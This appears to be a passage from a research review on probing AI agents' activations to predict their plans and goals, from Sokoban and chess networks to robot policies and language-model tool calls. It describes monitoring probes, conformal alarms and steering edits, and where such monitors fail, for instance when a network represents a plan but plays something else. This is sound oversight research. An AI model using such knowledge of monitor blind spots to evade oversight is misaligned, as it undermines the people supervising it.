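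One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and generally had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Probe accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was low but still higher than on a random network. Since the players alternate, the seventh move is only the network's fourth, so the network's look-ahead is much shorter than the Sokoban agent's. The results also varied with the kind of puzzle. The attention head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply captured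 the piece that had just moved.

Cruz also examined 609 positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network therefore seems to represent both lines before choosing between them. As with the two Sokoban routes, finding a future move in the activations doesn't prove that the agent will make it.

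Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many positions in which the network represents a winning line but plays something else. To find the move each intermediate layer favours, they passed its activations through the rest of the network with the later layers' contributions switched off. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The probe for the third move was still right in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones, so an observer relying on it would have predicted lines that the network never began.

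The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. To test whether a preference for safe play was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. This is good causal evidence that later processing can overrule a plan, so a probe on the middle of a network should be checked against what the final layers do.

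### Agents that plan openly, implicitly or not at all

The Sokoban and chess researchers had to look for the plan in the activations. Some other agents produce one explicitly, by trying out actions in a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared four agents in Sokoban:

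- MuZero searches through imagined futures with a hand-designed procedure.
- Thinker has a world model too, but learns for itself how to use it.
- DRC has no world model but behaves as if it plans.
- IMPALA has no world model and shows no planning-like behaviour.

The task was to predict an agent's next five actions from the current board $S_t$, its current action $A_t$ and some extra information $I_t$:

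$$P(A_{t+1},\dots,A_{t+5} \mid S_t, A_t, I_t).$$

A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right. The predictor was a sizeable neural network trained on up to 50,000 steps of play. A second version, trained without $I_t$, is a serious outside baseline because it sees the whole board and learns from the agent's past behaviour.

For MuZero, $I_t$ was the imagined sequence that its search had visited most often. With 50,000 training steps, using this sequence raised the accuracy of predicting all five actions from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five actions were independent, per-action accuracy would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's imagined sequences brought a similar gain. The plan doesn't fully determine MuZero's later actions, because MuZero searches again at every step and may choose differently.

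The activations of DRC and IMPALA helped less. The paper describes both gains as moderate, but Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's gain minimal in their slides. A gain doesn't prove that the activations contain a plan, because they may only describe the current board in a form that the predictor learns from more easily.

The modest result for DRC is surprising, given that a probe can predict box moves 50 steps ahead. One likely reason is that Chung and colleagues trained their agents for only 25 million steps, a tenth as many as Bush and colleagues used, and the 2024 Sokoban study found that most of the benefit of extra thinking time developed over the first 70 million steps. Chung and colleagues also tried to predict the agent's exact steps in order, whereas the best Sokoban probe predicts where boxes will go but not when. Their predictor also had to learn how DRC stores its routes, while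 the square-by-square probes had this structure built in.

In a second test, Chung and colleagues painted a random floor tile blue, which had no effect on the game, and predicted whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. Explicit plans improved this prediction considerably, since the world model had learned to predict the whole board. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not improve it, since those agents had no reason to track the tile. An observer may therefore learn little from an agent's internals about an event that matters to people but never affected the agent's reward.

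Simulation can also predict what an agent will do, without interpreting its activations. For DRC and IMPALA, the researchers trained a separate world model, let the agent play five steps in it, and gave the result to the predictor. With an accurate world model, this worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker. Whether the agent plans makes little difference, because the simulation runs the policy and records what it does.

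To see how the two methods fail, Chung and colleagues made the world model inaccurate in three ways. They shrank it, replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, or displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position. The small model once predicted a box passing through a wall, and in the third setting the agent vanished from the predicted board.

Action predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than those from explicit plans, but neither method held up consistently better for the blue tile. An agent that plays in a faulty simulation may see boards unlike any in its training and behave in ways it never would in the real game. MuZero's search can still produce a useful plan when the predicted boards are wrong, if the model gets rewards and values roughly right. Simulation also requires a model that predicts everything the agent sees, which may be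 impractical when the input is video from a moving car.

### When the activations add little

Some agents' goals can be predicted as well from what the agent observes as from its internal activations. A transformer with about 5 million parameters learned to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which the player gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Linear probes on its activations predicted candidate goals with high accuracy, but probes given only the raw observation did equally well. The surroundings and the inventory often make the sensible next action obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations did not redirect the agent.

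The agent's behaviour did change when researchers altered its weights. They trained copies to pursue a single reward, such as killing cows, and transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the copy at the new task. The agent may therefore have a set of reflexes for different situations, with no stored goal that a probe could find. This is uncertain because the probes were linear and covered only the goals the researchers thought of.

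A test with two agents illustrates how much the missing baseline matters. *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) placed the agents in a small grid with three corridors, each leading to a possible goal. Each agent knew its own goal but not its partner's, and both lost reward if they collided in a corridor. A probe that used one agent's activations to predict which corridor its partner would take had a macro F1 of 0.344 at the start, no better than chance, and 0.903 by step five.

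The rise shows that the activations came to contain information about the partner's choice. But by step five, the partner has also moved, and its position on the nine-by-seven grid may be enough to identify the corridor. The experiment had no probe on the raw observation, so nobody knows how much the activations added. Both agents also ran on the same network, so the probe may have picked up how that network would act in the partner's position, which doesn't require representing another agent's intentions.

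Adding the probe's direction to the activations slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next action but left its path unchanged. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35. The probe may have found a direction that the policy doesn't use. Alternatively, the policy may use the information but have rarely needed it, because the agent already had its own goal and a belief about its partner would mainly affect when the agent entered a corridor.

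### What makes a plan readable

The partner experiment used a modified DRC network, so the architecture that worked so well in Sokoban doesn't guarantee a readable plan. Keeping separate numbers for each square, as both this network and Leela do, does help. The same researcher also tried agents that play the cooking game Overcooked and compress the whole board into 64 numbers. Adding a probe's direction for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but because the numbers weren't linked to squares, the researcher couldn't tell which dish was involved or who was holding it. Memory between moves seems less important, since Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without it. That network appears to refine its plan from layer to layer.

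The task also has to make an early decision worthwhile. A Sokoban agent that pushes a box before it has found a route may lose the level, whereas the Craftax agent can often choose its next action from what is nearby. The Sokoban board also changes only as the agent expects, so a route worked out at step 5 can still be valid at step 55. An opponent, a slipping object or a moving obstacle would force the agent to reconsider. A probe could then decode the current plan correctly and still mispredict what the agent eventually does.

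Robot policies such as π0.5 learn differently from these agents. DRC's training rewards it for solving the whole level, and Leela's network learns to match the results of a search many moves deep. A robot policy mostly learns to reproduce the next second or so of a human demonstration. It may need to represent the object it is reaching for, but this training does less to make it work out the steps that follow.

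## Can a probe read the goal a robot policy is pursuing?

Robot policies may not plan as far ahead as the Sokoban agents do, but when a scene allows several tasks, a policy has to pursue one of them. Srivastava and Aqlan tested whether a probe can identify which one. They used OpenVLA on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, which share one scene. The executed goal of a run is the first of the ten goals that stays satisfied for five steps, regardless of the instruction. A run that reaches none of them counts as a stall.

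### From a probe to an alarm

The probe reads OpenVLA's activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the network generates its action. It compresses these 4,096 numbers to 256 and applies a logistic regression, which gives a probability for each outcome at every step. The training data came from ordinary runs, labeled with the executed goal.

These labels differed from the instruction only when a run stalled. OpenVLA completed the requested task in 78% of the 352 ordinary runs and stalled in the other 79. A probe could therefore do well in training largely by reading the instruction.

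An alarm also needs to know what the instruction permits. "Put the bowl on the plate" allows only that goal, while "do not put the bowl on the stove" allows the nine other goals and a stall. If $A$ is the set of allowed outcomes and $p(k \mid h_t)$ is the probability that the probe gives outcome $k$ from the activations $h_t$, the alarm score is

$$s_t = \max_{k \notin A} \log p(k \mid h_t) - \max_{k \in A} \log p(k \mid h_t).$$

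Suppose the instruction is to put the bowl on the plate, and the probe assigns a probability of 0.7 to the plate and 0.2 to the stove. The score is ln 0.2 − ln 0.7, or −1.25. If the two probabilities were reversed, the score would be 1.25. It would also be 1.25 if the instruction forbade the stove and the probe assigned 0.7 to the stove and 0.2 to the next most likely outcome.

The score has to stay above a threshold for ten steps in a row to raise an alarm, which filters out brief spikes but delays the alarm by nine steps. Srivastava and Aqlan set the threshold by conformal calibration, using held-out runs that followed the instruction to choose a value at which at most 10% of similar runs would raise a false alarm.

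### Told not to do a task

In 120 runs, the instruction forbade one of the ten tasks. OpenVLA carried out the forbidden task in 95 of them (79%) and stalled in the other 25. In 92 cases with a matching ordinary run, it did the task 81 times when the instruction requested it and 76 times when the instruction forbade it. Chance could easily explain that difference, although the confidence interval includes a reduction of up to 14 percentage points. None of the ten instructions used to train OpenVLA for these tasks contains a negation, so this training gave it little basis for learning what "not" requires. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports the same problem in π0.5, which completed the task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to do it.

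The alarm went off in all 95 runs in which OpenVLA did the forbidden task. It also went off in all 25 stalled runs, which count as compliant because the robot did nothing forbidden. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the instruction contains "not" would have done equally well.

The probe's probabilities explain this result. The probability it assigned to a task X stayed at 0.73 or higher up to layer 28 whether the instruction was "X", "not X" or "please X". With an instruction for another task, the probability of X fell to 0.05 or less. The readout thus reflected which task the instruction named, but not whether the instruction prohibited it.

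The network represented the negation in its activations but did not act on it. A separate linear detector distinguished "not" from equally short neutral words perfectly at layer 4 and with a balanced accuracy of 0.76 at layer 28 (chance is 0.5).

Some of the 25 extra alarms may have been right about what the robot was trying to do. OpenVLA stalled about as often when the instruction forbade a task as when it requested one, so many of those runs could be failed attempts at the forbidden task. The labels record only what the robot achieved, so they can't show whether it attempted the task.

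### Changing the instruction during a run

A better test is to change the instruction while the robot is moving, because some runs then follow the new instruction and others don't. Srivastava and Aqlan ran this test 285 times, using six pairs of tasks that share an object and switching in both directions. OpenVLA followed the new instruction in 99 runs, stalled in 163 and completed a wrong goal in 23. It followed the new instruction less often when the switch came later.

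They scored each predictor 60 steps after the switch, leaving out six runs that ended almost immediately. The table gives AUROCs for detecting runs in which the robot did not follow the new instruction. In the last column, only the 17 remaining runs with a wrong goal are positives.

| Predictor | All runs pooled | Within task pairs (95% interval) | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task pair and time of switch | 0.96 | 0.76 (0.63–0.87) | – |
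| Goal probe, layer 32 | 0.94 | 0.88 (0.81–0.95) | 0.96 |
| Goal probe, layer 4 | 0.81 | 0.67 (0.55–0.81) | 0.71 |
| Image and instruction only | 0.92 | 0.87 (0.78–0.94) | 0.93 |
| True object and gripper positions | 0.90 | 0.79 (0.66–0.87) | 0.98 |
| Probe for task success | 0.87 | 0.74 (0.63–0.87) | 0.75 |
| Uncertainty of the action tokens | 0.77 | 0.59 (0.49–0.68) | 0.67 |

The best predictor in the pooled column is a rule based only on which task replaced which and when, because compliance depended heavily on the switch. An operator who has already chosen a switch needs the within-pair figures, where the goal probe did better than that rule.

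The confidence intervals are wide because only ten of the twelve ordered task pairs had both outcomes. The probe's advantage over the timing rule was 0.13, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.26, so timing alone might do about as well. However, the rule was helped by using failure rates from the same runs it was scored on. The probe's advantage over the outside baseline was 0.02, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.06. Reading the activations may therefore have added nothing to what the image and instruction already revealed, and probably added at most about 0.06. The probe clearly beat the two ordinary failure detectors in the last two rows.

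*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for task success on LIBERO-Goal. Linear probes could predict success from the activations of OpenVLA and π0.5, but also from the features of DINOv2 and CLIP, two general-purpose image networks that have no access to the robot's policy.

Most of the runs that ignored the switch ended in a stall. The main AUROC therefore reflects how well the probe predicts whether the robot will get stuck more than how well it predicts which wrong object the robot will go for. The last column is more relevant to the next target, but it is based on 17 runs, and a probe given the true positions of the objects and the gripper did slightly better than the goal probe. Sixty steps also take about three seconds at LIBERO's usual speed, and the arm's movement may have revealed the target by then.

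With the calibrated threshold, the alarm caught 88% of the runs that ignored the switch and flagged 13% of those that followed it. The 13% is slightly above the intended 10%, which is unsurprising because calibration used runs without a switch, and its guarantee doesn't cover runs with one.

### Where an edit can change the goal

To find out which activations affect the action, Srivastava and Aqlan used activation patching on pairs of instructions with the same number of tokens. They ran OpenVLA on the same image with instruction $c$ and with instruction $d$. Then they repeated the run with $c$, but replaced the activations at chosen tokens in one layer with those from the run with $d$.

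To measure the effect, they compared the network's scores for different values of the first action token. If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the score difference after patching, and $\mathrm{LD}_c$ and $\mathrm{LD}_d$ are the differences in the two unpatched runs, the effect is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_c}{\mathrm{LD}_d - \mathrm{LD}_c}.$$

$\rho$ is 0 if the patch had no effect and 1 if it had the same effect as changing the instruction. For example, if the difference is −4 under $c$, 4 under $d$ and 2 after patching, $\rho$ is 6/8, or 0.75.

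Patching the instruction tokens gave 0.94 at layer 8, 0.69 at layer 12 and 0.18 from layer 16 onward. Patching the last prompt token gave 0.04 at layer 8 and 0.77 from layer 16 onward. Somewhere between layers 12 and 16, the information that determines the first action token moves from the words of the instruction to the end of the prompt.

Changing one token is much easier than changing the robot's task. Srivastava and Aqlan therefore tested edits in full runs and counted how often the robot carried out the other task:

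| Edit | Layer | Runs redirected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector added at the instruction tokens | 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors, or patches to the prompt only | 12–20 | 0 of 158 |
| Patch at every action token | 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patch at every action token | 24 | 15 of 18 |

The fixed vector is the average difference between the activations under the two instructions, computed from other runs. Adding such a vector to change behaviour is called steering. Steering worked at layer 8, before the later layers had processed the instruction.

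The later edits failed because OpenVLA produces one token for each component of the movement, and each new token can attend to the whole prompt. Patching the last prompt token at layer 16 moved the first component 95% of the way to its value under the other instruction. It moved the five other components measured at most 4% of the way, because their tokens could still attend to the original instruction. To redirect the robot with edits at layer 16 or later, the researchers had to patch every action token, using activations from a parallel run with the other instruction.

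The probe reads the last prompt token, where the goal is easy to decode in the middle layers. Yet patching that token alone at layer 16 redirected none of 18 full runs. The token affects the first component of the movement but doesn't control the task on its own. With only 18 runs, the result is also compatible with a true redirection rate of up to 18%.

### When the scene outweighs the instruction

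Grant and colleagues looked for the same gap between representation and behaviour in five robot policies. These were π0.5, GR00T N1.5, OpenVLA-OFT (a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements), and two smaller models, X-VLA and SmolVLA. Linear probes on the late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the instruction with an empty one to see how much the policies needed it. The table gives success rates in percent.

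| Policy | LIBERO-Object, correct | Empty | LIBERO-Goal, correct | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 89.2 | 0.0 | – | – |

Without an instruction, four of the five policies could often do the LIBERO-Object tasks, but they nearly always failed on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task. SmolVLA was the exception on LIBERO-Object, though another version of it kept most of its success without an instruction on easy tasks in a different benchmark.

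In another test on π0.5, Grant and colleagues changed the object's name while keeping the scene fixed. Across 220 runs on LIBERO-Object, the name had no detectable effect on where the gripper ended up.

They also recorded the policy's activations during one task and inserted them while it faced a different scene and instruction. In π0.5, they replaced the activations in the last two layers of the part that generates actions. The arm then followed the recorded task's movements in 99.6% of 1,968 runs, compared with about half (chance level) for random activations of the same size. A real arm followed the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other.

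This is weaker evidence than it looks about how π0.5 normally chooses a target. Overwriting the final layers almost determines the output, so we would expect the arm to repeat the recorded movement whatever the camera showed. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm with overwritten activations went to the old position in all 50 trials, while the unmodified policy went to the new one. The experiment shows that these layers contain the upcoming movement, but not that the policy usually ignores where objects are.

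The results for the other policies also depend on the measure. GR00T followed the recorded task in 57.0% of cases when the researchers compared the commanded actions, but in 6.7% when they compared the gripper's velocity and counted near-ties.

Grant and colleagues used a smaller edit to test the goal more directly. They identified the 20 of 1,024 dimensions in π0.5's final action layer that best separated the tasks, and replaced only those with values from another task. In three of five task pairs, the robot still completed its original task every time. The goal could be partly read from these dimensions, but replacing them usually didn't change the robot's behaviour. The edit may have been too small, since replacing 15 dimensions related to movement had equally little effect.

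Edits to the part of the policy that processes images and language were more successful. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then restored the missing signal at the instruction tokens. With one vector added at an early layer, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 of 150 for filler alone and 6 of 150 for a random vector. Similar edits worked for X-VLA, SmolVLA and GR00T, but not for OpenVLA-OFT. In π0.5, edits at layers 2 and 5 worked after a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed, which fits the finding in OpenVLA that steering has to happen early. These edits supplied a goal where there was none, and the researchers did not test whether such edits could override a competing instruction.

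### A signal that is present but too weak

If a policy encodes a goal that doesn't determine its action, the policy may never use that information, or something stronger may outweigh the goal's influence. Results from Jiang and colleagues suggest the second. They converted the intermediate activations of four policies into provisional actions and found that naming a different object changed those actions, but all four policies still went for the scene's usual object in most trials.

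*Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in world action models, robot policies that are built on video generators and predict future images as well as actions. The probe used the image tokens to classify each patch of an object as belonging to the requested object or to another one. This is harder than decoding a name from the instruction tokens, because the network has to connect the name to a place in the image.

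In a policy that mostly ignored instructions, the probe's accuracy averaged 51.5% over all layers, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After the policy was trained on pairs of demonstrations that started from the same image but had different instructions, its success in new scenes rose from 11% to 48%, and the probe's accuracy rose to 77.5%. This alone doesn't show that one improvement caused the other.

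For a causal test, they separated out the signal that marks the requested object. Let $x_{A,B}$ be the activations at object B when the instruction names object A. The signal is the average change at an object when the instruction starts to name it:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x_{A,A} - x_{B,A}) + (x_{B,B} - x_{A,B})\right].$$

In one layer of the OpenWAM policy, this signal had an average length of 3.4, while the difference between the two objects that stayed the same under both instructions had a length of 26.1. That difference includes the objects' appearance as well as any learned preference for one of them, so the two numbers don't directly measure the strength of the competitors.

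When Ji and colleagues added 32 times the instruction signal to the requested object, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. The gripper reached the requested object in 80.0% of runs, up from 7.0%. The signal can therefore redirect the robot, although it rarely did at its normal strength. Shifting the instruction-independent difference toward the requested object also raised the success rate to 50.8%. That edit is harder to interpret because it may have caused the later layers to process one object as if it were the other.

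A goal can thus be represented and have some causal influence without determining the action. Finding a signal for the requested object is therefore not enough to predict what the policy will do. An observer would also have to account for the policy's bias toward the usual object, and for how strongly the signal and the bias each affect the later layers.

Ji and colleagues also trained policies to make the requested object easier for a linear probe to identify, using labelled images but no new demonstrations. OpenWAM's average success on a benchmark of changed instructions rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. Such training might also make a probe's readout more useful, because the policy would pursue the requested object more often, but they did not test the readout as a warning.

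### Decoding positions and grasp points

A probe can also estimate where an object is, rather than name a task. In *ProbeAct*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the three-dimensional positions of task-relevant objects from OpenVLA-OFT's activations. It worked best at layer 8, where it explained 96.8% of the variation in position on held-out data, compared with 93.4% at layer 28. Keeping the activations in a coarse grid that preserved the layout of the image worked better than averaging them.

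The researchers then measured how far the decoded position and the place where the gripper first closed were from the object, in 300 runs with rearranged objects. In successful runs, the probe was off by 3.4 centimetres on average and the gripper by 7.8. In failed runs, the probe was off by 10 to 12 centimetres (the paper gives two different figures) and the gripper by 34.9. The policy's activations therefore still contained a rough estimate of the object's position in failed runs, even though the arm went somewhere else.

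The same result shows why object positions are a poor substitute for the target. In those failures, an observer who assumed the arm would go to the decoded position would usually have been wrong. *ProbeAct* instead uses the positions to detect failed grasps and help the robot try again. This raised success from 69.6% to 74.1%, but it detects a failure only after the gripper has closed on nothing or lifted without the object.

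Position information may also become less precise between a model's vision-language part and the part that generates actions. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that probes could decode the target object's position from both parts, but with a larger error in the second.

Generalising to new objects is also difficult. *Mind-VLA* (2026) describes a policy trained to represent the geometry of the requested object. When tested on objects left out of the probes' training, the probes picked the right one out of ten in 29% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. Without the object's name in the instruction, accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%, so the readout depended on the request.

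A probe for the intended grasp point comes closer to what an observer needs. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* trains one on successful runs and uses it as a lightweight failure monitor. But in a successful run, the grasped object is also the requested one, so the probe's training data has the same weakness as the labels for OpenVLA's goals.

Training a probe on failures would help if the labels record which object the arm went for. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a probe that predicts the type of failure, with a category for the wrong target. This probe can signal that the arm is heading for the wrong object, but it doesn't identify the object.

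## Can a language-model agent's next step be read before it is written?

A language-model agent acts by writing text that a program then carries out. Its target may be a tool (a function such as a weather lookup), an element on a screen, or the next square in a grid described in words. For example, if a user asks an agent to move a meeting to Friday, the agent may first write some reasoning, then the name of a calendar tool, and then details such as the date. An observer can probe the network before the reasoning, when it has read the prompt but written nothing, or after the reasoning, just before it writes the tool's name.

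At the later point, the observer hardly needs a probe, because the network's ordinary output gives a probability for every possible next token and so shows which name is likely to follow. The observer can also wait for the complete call and check it before it runs, which isn't possible with a moving robot arm. A probe would be more useful if it revealed the choice before a long stretch of reasoning, or several actions ahead.

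### A rhyme chosen before its line

Poetry provides good evidence that a language model can represent a word and use it before writing it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". The researchers had trained a replacement network that approximates the model's computations with 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

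The researchers then suppressed both words in the original model and added "green" at the line break. This changed how the line was likely to end, but the same edit at other tokens had no effect. They also added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the added word in 70% of cases. The model also changed the earlier words of the line to fit the new ending.

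This shows that the early signal helps cause the later word, but reading the signal would not always reveal that word in advance. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the replacement network may miss some plans. Even when the features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, an observer would still have had to guess which word the model would write.

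Some other models contain information about the coming rhyme at the line break but don't use it there. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of open models. In the largest model of each, linear probes predicted the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the next token. The study then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. At the best layer, this made 63% of lines take the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those two models relied on the last word of the first line throughout.

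A rhyme also puts an unusually tight constraint on a later word. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes for the token eight places ahead did about as well as guessing from word frequencies. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that even large models seldom plan far ahead in couplets, although they often identify a rhyme early.

### Which tool will the agent call?

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to read the choice of tool from the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. For each tool, they averaged the activations from two or three example requests to get a vector. For a new request, their readout picks the tool whose vector is closest in direction to the request's activations. They also used the difference between two tools' vectors to steer the model from one tool to the other.

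In tests on eight models with a list of 15 invented tools, the steering edit made the models write the name of the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of cases, compared with at most 1% without it. Many failures occurred because four of the tool names began with "get". An edit at the last layer can change only the first token, so after writing "get", a model asked about the weather still went on to complete the name of the weather tool.

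At the last layer, the edit did little more than raise the score of the tool name's first token. In the middle layers, at least 92% of the switches remained after the researchers removed the part of the edit that directly raises the tool names' scores. Middle-layer activations therefore influence the choice of tool before the network turns it into a word.

The readout is less impressive as a prediction, because a separate text network given only the request identified the correct tool about as well. When the candidates were ten similar tools, the readout scored between 43% and 77% in three models, and the separate network scored 75%.

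In a harder test, Wu and colleagues shuffled the list of tools, which sometimes changed the model's call for the same request. A predictor given only the request and the set of tools can't determine which call belongs to which order. The last-layer readout clearly followed the model's actual call only in Gemma 3 4B, where it matched the call made under the same order 172 times and the call made under the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 in Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 in Llama 3.1 8B.

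The same vectors predicted wrong tool calls only slightly better than a simple rule did. Models were more likely to choose the wrong tool when a request was about equally close to two tools, and this signal had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79. Each model made only 10 to 19 errors, nearly all on lists where several tools had example requests. A rule that checked only for such lists had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75, and within those lists the signal's AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.63.

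### Where will the agent click?

Some web agents see a screenshot with numbered boxes around the buttons and links, and they act by writing the number of a box. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) left such an agent unchanged and trained small networks to choose the action and the box, using the activations the agent computes while it reads the prompt. When the small networks were confident, the system carried out their choice. Otherwise, the agent wrote its action as usual.

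On websites not in the training data, the small networks alone got 37.9% of steps right, compared with 40.9% for the 4-billion-parameter agent. On the 37% of steps where the networks gave their choice a probability of at least 50%, they were right 68.6% of the time and the agent was right 60.3% of the time. The activations therefore contain a good deal of information about the correct click before the agent writes anything.

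However, predicting the correct click is different from predicting the agent's click. The small networks learned from recorded demonstrations, and Gan and colleagues also scored them against demonstrations. When the networks were right and the agent was wrong, an observer could not have used their predictions to tell where the agent was about to click. Training them on the agent's own clicks, including its mistakes, would make them more useful for predicting its next click.

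Attention may concentrate on the click location only while the agent is writing it. *Decoupling What from Where* (2026) measured the share of attention on the image that fell near the correct location, in one layer and averaged over heads. The share was about 4% at the last token of the prompt and 10% to 11% after the horizontal coordinate. Evenly spread attention would give 2.6%.

Some attention heads carry more information about the next target than others. *GUI-AIMA* (2025) describes an agent that uses its attention to choose where to click. Keeping only the 30% of heads with the largest learned weights left its accuracy nearly unchanged, at 53.5% on a difficult benchmark, while keeping only the bottom 30% reduced it to 38.1%. *GUI-Actor* (2025) similarly trains an attention map to identify the element to click. In such agents the map determines the click, so it shows the target reliably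 but not much before the agent acts.

An observer would most want to predict wrong clicks. In *ConClick*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined ten models on five datasets and found that 74% to 88% of wrong clicks landed on another element rather than on the background. In one model's failures, attention did not consistently favour the correct element over the wrong one, so attention might help flag doubtful clicks.

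Different models often made the same mistake. In 55% to 79% of the cases that at least two models got wrong, several models clicked the same wrong element. Running a second model on the same screen would therefore be a strong baseline, because its click might reveal the first model's mistake without access to the first model's activations.

### Planning a route through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for plans several actions long. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to move to a goal in square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side. It received the whole grid as text, with one token per cell, and wrote some reasoning before each move. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring the grids made no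 significant difference.

In grids where the model needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves in these grids were wrong, and three quarters of those went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

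To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded its activations at three tokens before the reasoning and again after it. They trained a probe to use these activations and a cell's coordinates to predict whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A two-layer probe classified about 70% of cells correctly, while a linear probe never exceeded 39%. The researchers conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly.

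The comparison doesn't establish this, because the linear probe had a handicap. Its score for "goal" at the cell $(x, y)$ has the form

$$s(x,y) = w^{\top}h + ux + vy + b.$$

Moving one cell to the right changes the score by $u$, whatever the activations are. The probe therefore can't move the score's peak to the goal, even if the activations encode the goal's position linearly. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

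The two-layer probe's map usually marked the true positions of the agent and the goal, but it also gave nearby cells the same labels. According to a poster by Arghal and colleagues, only 7% to 30% of the cells it labelled as agent or goal were correct, depending on the label and the size of the grid. Its best single guess was still less than two cells from the true position on average. The map's overall accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

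The researchers also found that, on average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. This is only weak evidence that the model chooses sensible moves from an imprecise picture of the grid. In open space, two of the four directions usually lead toward the goal, so even a random map would justify about half of the wrong moves. The real grid also accounted for the model's moves slightly better overall, since 87% of them were optimal on the real grid and 83% on the decoded map.

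A second kind of probe, a small transformer, predicted the next ten moves from the same three tokens. It had to output all ten at once, so it could not build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. The best version got the next move right in 41.5% of cases using activations from before the reasoning, and in 66.5% using activations from after it. The later activations gave better predictions for sequences of up to four moves, but the earlier ones gave better predictions from five moves on, with all five moves right in 7.3% of cases and all seven in 3.8%.

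Reasoning therefore seems to shift what the activations encode from a rough map and a longer plan toward the immediate move. The longer plan may still be available, because the model could have written it into the reasoning, where later tokens can attend to it.

Random guessing would get five moves right in 0.1% of cases, but a probe that had learned only common sequences of moves would beat that too, because many routes contain straight stretches. A program that finds the shortest route would be a better baseline. The 7.3% is also very weak as an advance readout compared with the Sokoban probes, which predicted most box moves 50 steps ahead. The 66.5% after the reasoning is less useful than it looks, because by then the model's output probabilities are close to 1 for the move it is about to make.

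Activation patching gave no evidence that the model uses the information at the tokens where the probes found it. Patching one layer at those tokens did not change the moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. The map probe had no category for keys, so the study does not show whether a detour to a useless key is visible in the activations before it starts.

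### Failure three steps ahead

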